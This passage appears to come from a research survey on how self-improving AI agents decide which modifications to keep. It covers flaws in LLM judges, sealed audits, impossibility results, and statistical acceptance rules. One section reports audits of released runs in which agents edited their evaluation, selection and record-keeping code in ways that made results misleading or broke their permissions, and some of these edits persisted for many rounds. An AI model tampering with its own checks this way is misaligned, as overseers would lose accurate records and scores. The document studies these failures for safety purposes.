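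Zhou got much better results by having the judge write down its own solution before comparing it with the proposed answer. In a sample of 128 questions, the judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when its instructions only told it to recompute the answer. Solving the problem independently gives the judge new evidence, so a wrong answer passes only if the judge makes the same mistake. The method also prevented the false acceptances when used as a training reward, though it didn't make the model more accurate. It requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that the system can compare exactly. In another test, a judge too weak to solve the programming problems did worse when it committed to its own solution first.

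A hidden set of tasks doesn't help much if its judge has the same preferences as the judge inside the loop. Chen and colleagues put this as a formula. Let b be the amount by which the development judge overrates a system, and λ the share of this bias that the audit's judge has too. If the audit's other errors average out, it overstates the improvement by

λ × (b for the final system − b for the initial system).

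If the loop increases the bias by 20 points and the two judges share half of it, the audit will overstate the improvement by 10 points, however many new tasks it contains. Zhou's panel shows that choosing a judge from another company doesn't guarantee a low λ. SEAL avoids this problem on Atari because its audit uses game scores.

Judges can also be too imprecise to rank small changes, even when nobody trains against them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) had a language model turn images of tables into web-page code and revise each result seven times. A language-model judge scored the versions, and a fixed formula compared them with the correct table. The judge gave the same score to 37% to 49% of pairs of differing versions.

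Kim then calculated what would have happened if the system had accepted a revision only when its judge score was higher by a set margin. No margin improved on the first version in both of the collections he tested. On the financial tables, the only margins that avoided making results worse were those that accepted no revisions. Some revisions were better, though, and always choosing the best version would have raised the average accuracy score for those tables from 0.792 to about 0.811.

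*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a system that uses an LLM judge without giving it the final decision. The system rewrites the instructions of AI agents that review contracts and code. It applies a change only if the change passes a set of mechanical checks and the judge approves it. It then reruns the tests and keeps the change only if the pass rate has not fallen. The judge can't overrule a mechanical rejection.

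Over about 50 rounds, these automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. The judge had approved six changes that then lowered the measured results, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. It had read the proposed text, but that wasn't enough to predict how the agent would behave. These figures come from single runs on small test sets, most with fewer than 20 cases, and from one family of models.

Automatic checks can also fail when their labels are wrong. In the same project, a data error labeled a faulty contract as acceptable, so the system treated the agent's correct objection as a mistake and deleted the tax rules that had produced it.

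A fixed judge has a drawback too, because it may be unable to recognize work better than it was designed to assess. *RecurSE* (2026) describes a judge that trains on rewards from an up-to-date copy of itself, and reports better results than with a frozen checker or an external judge. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), agents and their evaluators improve together, and the objective changes only between stages. The system made progress on writing papers and proofs, which a fixed benchmark couldn't score directly. Neither result shows that outside checks are unnecessary, because part of *RecurSE*'s evidence comes from external benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues point out that the Red Queen system tests each new evaluator against a fixed outside reference.

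### Tampering in released runs

An agent that can edit its scaffold may affect more than its tests. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for edits that made results misleading or broke the rules the agent was supposed to follow. They examined released records from four self-improving systems and from ScientistOne, an automated research system that edits its workspace but not its own scaffold.

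They classified each problem by where it occurred and what it violated. The five locations are running a version, evaluating it, selecting which versions to keep, recording results, and passing information to later rounds. The seven requirements are that:

- measurements support the claims based on them;
- records match what happened;
- the system follows the required procedure;
- actions stay within their permissions;
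- protected files and data remain intact;
- results have the correct source;
- nothing required is missing.

Real edits had no verified labels, so Wang and colleagues built a test to choose an auditor. A language model inserted pairs of edits into real changes. The edits in each pair had the same location and apparent purpose, but only one broke a requirement. The auditor they chose, GPT 5.6 Luna, found 74.9% of the harmful edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. A stronger model found 86.7% and wrongly flagged 9.3%, but cost about 30 times as much.

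| System | Rounds with at least one finding |
|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% |
| AFlow | 18.3% |

Many of the flagged edits stayed in use. The final best agent's ancestry contained an average of 5.2 flagged edits in HyperAgents and 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Some dated from the first ten rounds and lasted through runs of 80 to 100 rounds. In HyperAgents, 59% of the flagged edits concerned evaluation, but in ADAS the largest group, 42%, concerned running the agent. Protecting only the evaluation code would therefore miss many of them.

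These rates come from a single auditor that makes mistakes. If it had a 6.3% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless edit, independently of the others, it would report at least one problem in 48% of rounds made up of ten harmless edits. The true rate of false alarms may be lower, because the harmless edits in the test resembled tampering more closely than most ordinary edits. The auditor also missed about a quarter of the planted problems. The classification doesn't depend on intent or on whether an edit benefited the agent, so a careless gap in the records can count as a finding.

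SEAL would prevent some of this tampering from affecting which candidates it accepts, because its audit runs outside the code that the agent can edit. But SEAL only compares scores, so it will accept a candidate that plays as well as the incumbent even if that candidate damages its own records.

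## Do the guarantees survive many modifications and a changing world?

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic acceptance rule can judge every possible modification correctly when agents can be any computer program. Such a rule would always have to finish with a yes or a no, never accept a candidate that isn't better than the incumbent (soundness), and never reject one that is (completeness).

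In the proof, a program is good if it stops and prints 1 when given the input 0. Suppose the incumbent prints 0, so it is bad. The candidate contains the acceptance rule and, by a standard theorem of Kleene's, a description of its own code. It runs the rule on itself, then prints 0 if the rule accepts it, which makes it bad, and 1 if the rule rejects it, which makes it good. The rule is therefore wrong either way.

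The same argument applies to any measure that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another. Either guarantee is easy to achieve alone, since a rule that rejects every modification is sound and one that accepts every modification is complete. A Gödel machine, which requires a proof of improvement, is sound but misses infinitely many real improvements.

Weaker requirements can't be met either. No search procedure can always find an improvement when the agent's proposals include one, even if it can read the code that generates the proposals. No randomized rule can guarantee being wrong at most a third of the time. Keeping the rule secret, as in a sealed audit, may stop particular agents from building the candidate that defeats it, but that candidate still exists, so secrecy doesn't restore the general guarantee.

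Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their methods are classical and that the first result is close to Rice's theorem (1953), under which no program can decide any nontrivial question about what programs do. The results concern the worst case and don't imply that self-improvement is impossible. They also don't apply to a rule that uses input from a person.

### What a time limit restores

The guarantees hold again if the system limits how long each program may run, how many proposals it considers and how long the agent may take to generate each one. It can then run every candidate and return the first whose score within the time limit beats the incumbent's. The self-referential candidate would have to run the whole search inside itself, which takes longer than the limit, so it scores 0 and no longer causes a problem.

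But these guarantees cover only the time-limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of modifications that all raise this score while the true score falls. With ten tasks, the series looks like this:

| Accepted modifications | Correct in time | Correct but too slow | Wrong | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
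| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each modification makes the agent faster at one task and breaks another. The system measures only the first effect, because the broken task already counted as a failure. This happens without an adversary or self-reference. None of the baselines discussed earlier would help, since each version beats the incumbent, the original and the best score so far. Penalizing losses wouldn't help either, because the measured score never falls.

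Moser and colleagues advise keeping the short limit for routine tests and periodically re-testing with a larger one. If the larger limit is long enough for the slow answers, the original agent scores 10 and the version after three modifications scores 7. The system needs a saved copy of an older version to make this comparison and undo the damage. If it re-tests after every third modification, the agent in this example can lose three tasks before anyone notices.

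Raising the limit doesn't remove the weakness, because the construction works for any fixed limit that leaves time to read a task and answer it. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast an agent's true score could fall if its proposals adapted to the schedule of re-tests.

### Errors over a sequence of updates

A better score can mean that an agent has become able to solve new tasks, or only that it finds solutions more often. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, separates the two using small programs made of seven logical operators. Giving a search procedure examples of its mistakes cut the average number of calls to the checker from 1,094 to about 10, but the 2,187 results it could produce stayed the same. Allowing edits to all seven operators instead of four raised the number of possible results from 81 to 2,187. If the permissions and the checker stay fixed,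 no number of improvements to the search can extend that range.

Lu separately gives conditions for reliably deciding, over a whole run, which modifications are worth keeping. Suppose that at decision i, whatever has happened so far, the chance of accepting a bad modification is at most δᵢ. Then the chance of accepting any bad modification during the run is at most δ₁ + δ₂ + …, with one term for every decision, including rejections. The decisions don't have to be independent, so the agent may learn from earlier ones.

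One way to meet this condition is to draw fresh tasks for every comparison and run the incumbent and the candidate on the same tasks. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the system accepts the candidate only when its average improvement exceeds

τ + b + √(2 ln(1/δ) / m),

where τ is the improvement required, m is the number of tasks and δ is the error allowed for this decision. The allowance b covers any difference between the improvement on the test and the improvement in deployment.

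This requires many test tasks. With 100 comparisons and an overall error rate of 5%, each comparison gets a δ of 0.0005. Even if τ and b are zero, a candidate tested on 2,000 tasks must beat the incumbent by about 8.7 percentage points, and the run uses 200,000 tasks. Reducing the required lead to one point takes about 152,000 tasks per comparison. In the earlier example, REUSE could still detect an improvement of about 6 points in round 100 using the same 2,000 tasks throughout.

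Lu's method needs fresh tasks because a hidden test can become easier to pass with reuse, even if the agent never sees it. Suppose the test is one task drawn at random from 100, and the agent has 100 candidates, each of which can do a different one of those tasks and nothing else. The first candidate has a 1% chance of passing. Each rejection rules out one task, so the chance rises with every attempt until, after 99 rejections, the last candidate is certain to pass. An agent that keeps trying will therefore always get a candidate accepted, even though that candidate fails 99% of the tasks.

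If each candidate gets a new task, its chance of passing stays at 1%. The chance that at least one of the 100 passes is still 63%, but the error budget reflects this risk, because 100 decisions at 1% each add up to 100%.

Lu therefore notes that SEAL, which reuses a hidden audit, needs a separate argument for its validity. Counting possible histories, as described earlier, can provide that argument for a test with thousands of tasks, but it gives no protection in the one-task example.

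Testing cannot determine the allowance b if all the tests share the same fault. In Lu's extreme example, the test always shows an improvement of 1 when the true change is −1. Testing on more tasks only increases confidence in the wrong conclusion. The correct allowance is 2, which would prevent the system from accepting any modifications.

### Improvement fidelity

Adopting a modification can itself create a difference between test and deployment. When a self-driving car changes lanes more often, nearby drivers respond, and when a poker player changes strategy, so do its opponents. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, compare the improvement measured by a verifier, meaning a cheap test, with the improvement after deployment:

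Δ_V = V(candidate) − V(incumbent),

Δ* = J(candidate, in the world it creates) − J(incumbent, in the world it creates).

V is the verifier's score and J is real performance. Improvement fidelity is the extent to which Δ_V and Δ* agree on which modifications are improvements and how they rank. It concerns the modifications the agent actually proposes, which may be a small and unusual subset of the possible ones.

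A verifier can rank versions of an agent almost perfectly and still be wrong about every proposal it receives. Suppose 100 versions have true scores evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the verifier scores them all correctly except for two neighbours, whose scores it swaps. Its average error is about 0.0002, and its ranking has a correlation above 0.9999 with the true one. If the agent is using the better of those two versions and always proposes switching to the worse one, the verifier approves a harmful modification every time.

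The harm in this example is small, because the neighbours' true scores differ by only about 0.01. If the verifier's error is at most ε for every version, the version it scores highest has a true score at most 2ε below the best. The same factor of two appears in Opryshko and colleagues' proof. A small average error does not guarantee this, because the agent may keep proposing the few versions that the verifier gets badly wrong.

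Wang and colleagues measured how often changes that the verifier rated as improvements made the player worse in Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker. The share rose from 2.5% when opponents adapted for one step to 51.7% when they adapted for eight.

They also examined 90 held-out decisions, 30 each from Leduc poker, the even simpler Kuhn poker, and a cooperation game from the Melting Pot suite. Each decision offered several candidates and the option of keeping the incumbent. In 51 of the 90, none of the verifier's top-scored options was among the truly best ones. In some of those 51, the verifier's choice may still have been an improvement, such as the second-best option. The games also involve other players who respond to the agent, so the proportion is weak evidence of how often this happens elsewhere.

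Realistic tests, in which the world can respond, usually take too many resources to run on every candidate. Wang and colleagues' validator, PIVOT-KG, selects which candidates to test. It uses separate calibration data to estimate how the verifier's results usually differ from realistic ones. It then estimates how much each possible test would reduce the expected loss from choosing wrongly, and runs the test with the largest reduction per unit of resources. Each test runs the candidate and the incumbent under the same starting conditions and random events. PIVOT-KG uses the result to update its estimates for that candidate and similar ones. When the testing budget runs out, it chooses the option with the highest expected performance, which may be the incumbent.

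The main comparisons measured regret, which here means how far the chosen option fell short of the best one. The scales differ between simulations.

| Simulation | Realistic tests per decision | Regret when choosing tests uniformly | Regret with PIVOT-KG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 2 | 0.046 | 0.009 |
| Kuhn poker | 2 | 0.058 | 0.056 |
| Melting Pot | 2 | 1.742 | 0.836 |
| Motorway driving, redesigned | 4 | 0.0435 | 0.0055 |

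The gains in Leduc poker and the redesigned driving test were clear. The Kuhn result was tiny, and the Melting Pot result was too uncertain to show which method was better. In another Melting Pot comparison, with a shorter period of adaptation, PIVOT-KG did worse, with a regret of 1.610 against 1.035. There was no clear difference in two earlier versions of the driving test at their main budgets, and the results from a second driving simulator were also inconclusive.

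In 97% of the 90 decisions, PIVOT-KG tested at least one of the two candidates that mattered most. But by its own estimate, the noise in a test was on average about 14 times the verifier's margin between the top two candidates, so testing the right candidate often wasn't enough.

All of these results come from simulations, including those meant to represent deployment. The simulations also treat each decision in isolation. Wang and colleagues leave to future work the case where an agent keeps modifying itself while the world keeps adapting to it.

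### Conditions for reliable self-evolution

Agents often modify themselves to fix failures, but a fix can break something that used to work. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition under which a change to an agent's scaffold, with the underlying language model unchanged, is still an improvement overall.

Let Z be the share of tasks that the agent currently fails, and L the average improvement on those tasks multiplied by Z. Let δ be a limit on the average change, in either direction, on the tasks that it currently gets right. Then

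overall improvement ≥ L − (1 − Z)δ.

Suppose an agent fails 30% of its tasks, and a modification raises its success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points. This adds 6 points to its overall success rate. If its performance on the other 70% changes by at most 5 points on average, it loses at most 3.5 points there, so the overall gain is at least 2.5 points. If the limit is 10 points instead, the possible loss is 7 points, which exceeds the 6-point gain. The condition then fails, although the modification may still be an improvement.

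Cai and colleagues turn this into an acceptance rule called Two-Gate. Their rule estimates both effects from test data and accepts a candidate only if the guaranteed gain is still positive after subtracting margins for error. With high probability, the final agent is then better than the first by at least the sum of the gains guaranteed at each adoption. As with Lu's error budget, this holds even if later steps depend on earlier ones. The guarantee limits how many modifications the rule can accept, since performance can't exceed 100%. An agent that starts at 60% and gains at least 2 points each time can make at most 20 modifications.

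The proof requires a fixed performance measure between 0 and 1, and test data separate from the data used to design the candidate. Each time the system adopts a candidate, it must collect new records of which tasks the new agent gets right, because the old records describe the previous agent and have already influenced the choice of its successor.

Cai and colleagues also assume that users' tasks don't depend on which agent is in use. This can easily be false. If a coding agent becomes good at small repairs, users may start asking it for large ones, and its success rate could then fall even though it has improved at every kind of task.

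They provide corrections for two departures from this ideal. If the mix of tasks drifts over time, the correction subtracts each step's drift, measured by total variation distance, even when the system accepts no modification. Suppose five adopted modifications guarantee 2 points each, but the tasks drift by 0.1 points in each of 100 steps. The correction is 10 points, which cancels the entire guarantee. If the mix of tasks depends on the agent, the correction subtracts the distance between the mix the candidate would receive and the mix the incumbent receives. To use this correction in an acceptance rule, someone must set an upper bound on that distance before deployment, when no one has seen the new mix.

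The guarantee covers average performance, so the agent can still get much worse at some kinds of task. With δ at 5 points, it could begin to fail every task in a group that made up 5% of its former successes. A successful first modification doesn't guarantee further progress. Cai and colleagues construct two cases with the same initial agent, tests and first improvement, but the agent finds another improvement in only one of them.

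Two-Gate also stops accepting modifications when few failures remain, because it counts the whole permitted change on successful tasks as a possible loss. If every task is pass or fail and δ is 5 points, it can accept nothing once the agent fails fewer than about 4.8% of tasks, because even repairing every failure would gain less than the possible loss. A second rule estimates the candidate's actual losses and can approve further progress, but smaller gains take more tests to confirm.

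An experiment on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, shows that a cautious rule can reject many modifications that appear to meet its target. The target required repaired failures to add at least 5 points overall and performance on other tasks to change by at most 50 points on average. Of 288 attempts, generated in three ways, about 95 appeared to meet this target on separate tasks. A related acceptance rule, with 48 test tasks for each group of candidates, approved only two. Further runs supported one of the rejected candidates, with an overall gain of at least 5.6 points on the separate tasks.

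The figure of 95 is based on noisy estimates. The target is also loose, because under Cai and colleagues' own condition it would guarantee an overall improvement only for an agent that failed more than 90% of its tasks. The experiment illustrates the downside of demanding strong evidence, but does not test whether guaranteed gains accumulate in practice.

### Comparing the four analyses

| Source | Main assumptions | Result for a series of modifications |
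|---|---|---|
| Moser and colleagues | Fixed limits on time and proposals | The time-limited score can rise at every step while the true score falls |
| Lu | Fresh tests and a correct allowance for deployment | The risk of any bad modification stays within a budget |
| Wang and colleagues | Calibration data and some realistic tests | None: the method treats each decision separately |
| Cai and colleagues | A fixed measure, refreshed data and tasks that don't depend on the agent | Guaranteed gains add up |

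Cai and colleagues' result that gains add up is compatible with Moser and colleagues' series of harmful modifications because it assumes that the tests measure the performance that matters. In the ten-task example, the time limit hides all ten of the original agent's correct answers and none of the final agent's, so the measured score rises by five while the true score falls by five. Each modification would raise the measured score by one task in ten and lower the true score by the same amount, so b in Lu's rule would have to be at least 0.2, and the rule would reject the modification.

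If the measured score is never wrong by more than ε for any version, errors of this kind can overstate the whole run's improvement by at most 2ε, however many modifications it includes, as in the proof for sealed audits. Cai and colleagues make the same correction when their measure differs from what users want. This bound is useful only when ε is small, and in the ten-task example ε is as large as the score's entire range.

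Wang and colleagues' experiments conflict more directly with the assumption that the agent doesn't affect its tasks. Opponents who adapt can turn a gain into a loss even if the rules of the game stay the same. Cai and colleagues' correction could cover this if a game against different opponents counted as a different task, but the distance between the old and new tasks might then be large enough to leave no guarantee. Fresh tests don't solve the problem if they all use opponents who haven't yet adapted. Lu's b would have to cover the difference, and Lu gives no method for estimating it. PIVOT-KG's calibration addresses that gap but doesn't provide a guaranteed limit for b.

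The four analyses also lead to different decisions when the evidence is weak. Lu's rule and Two-Gate keep the incumbent unless a candidate has clearly proved better, so they miss many improvements. PIVOT-KG also counts a missed improvement as a loss, and may adopt a candidate that is only probably better. Adopting such a candidate makes sense if the system can detect a mistake and restore the old version, but is much riskier if the modification can damage the records or tests needed for detection and recovery.
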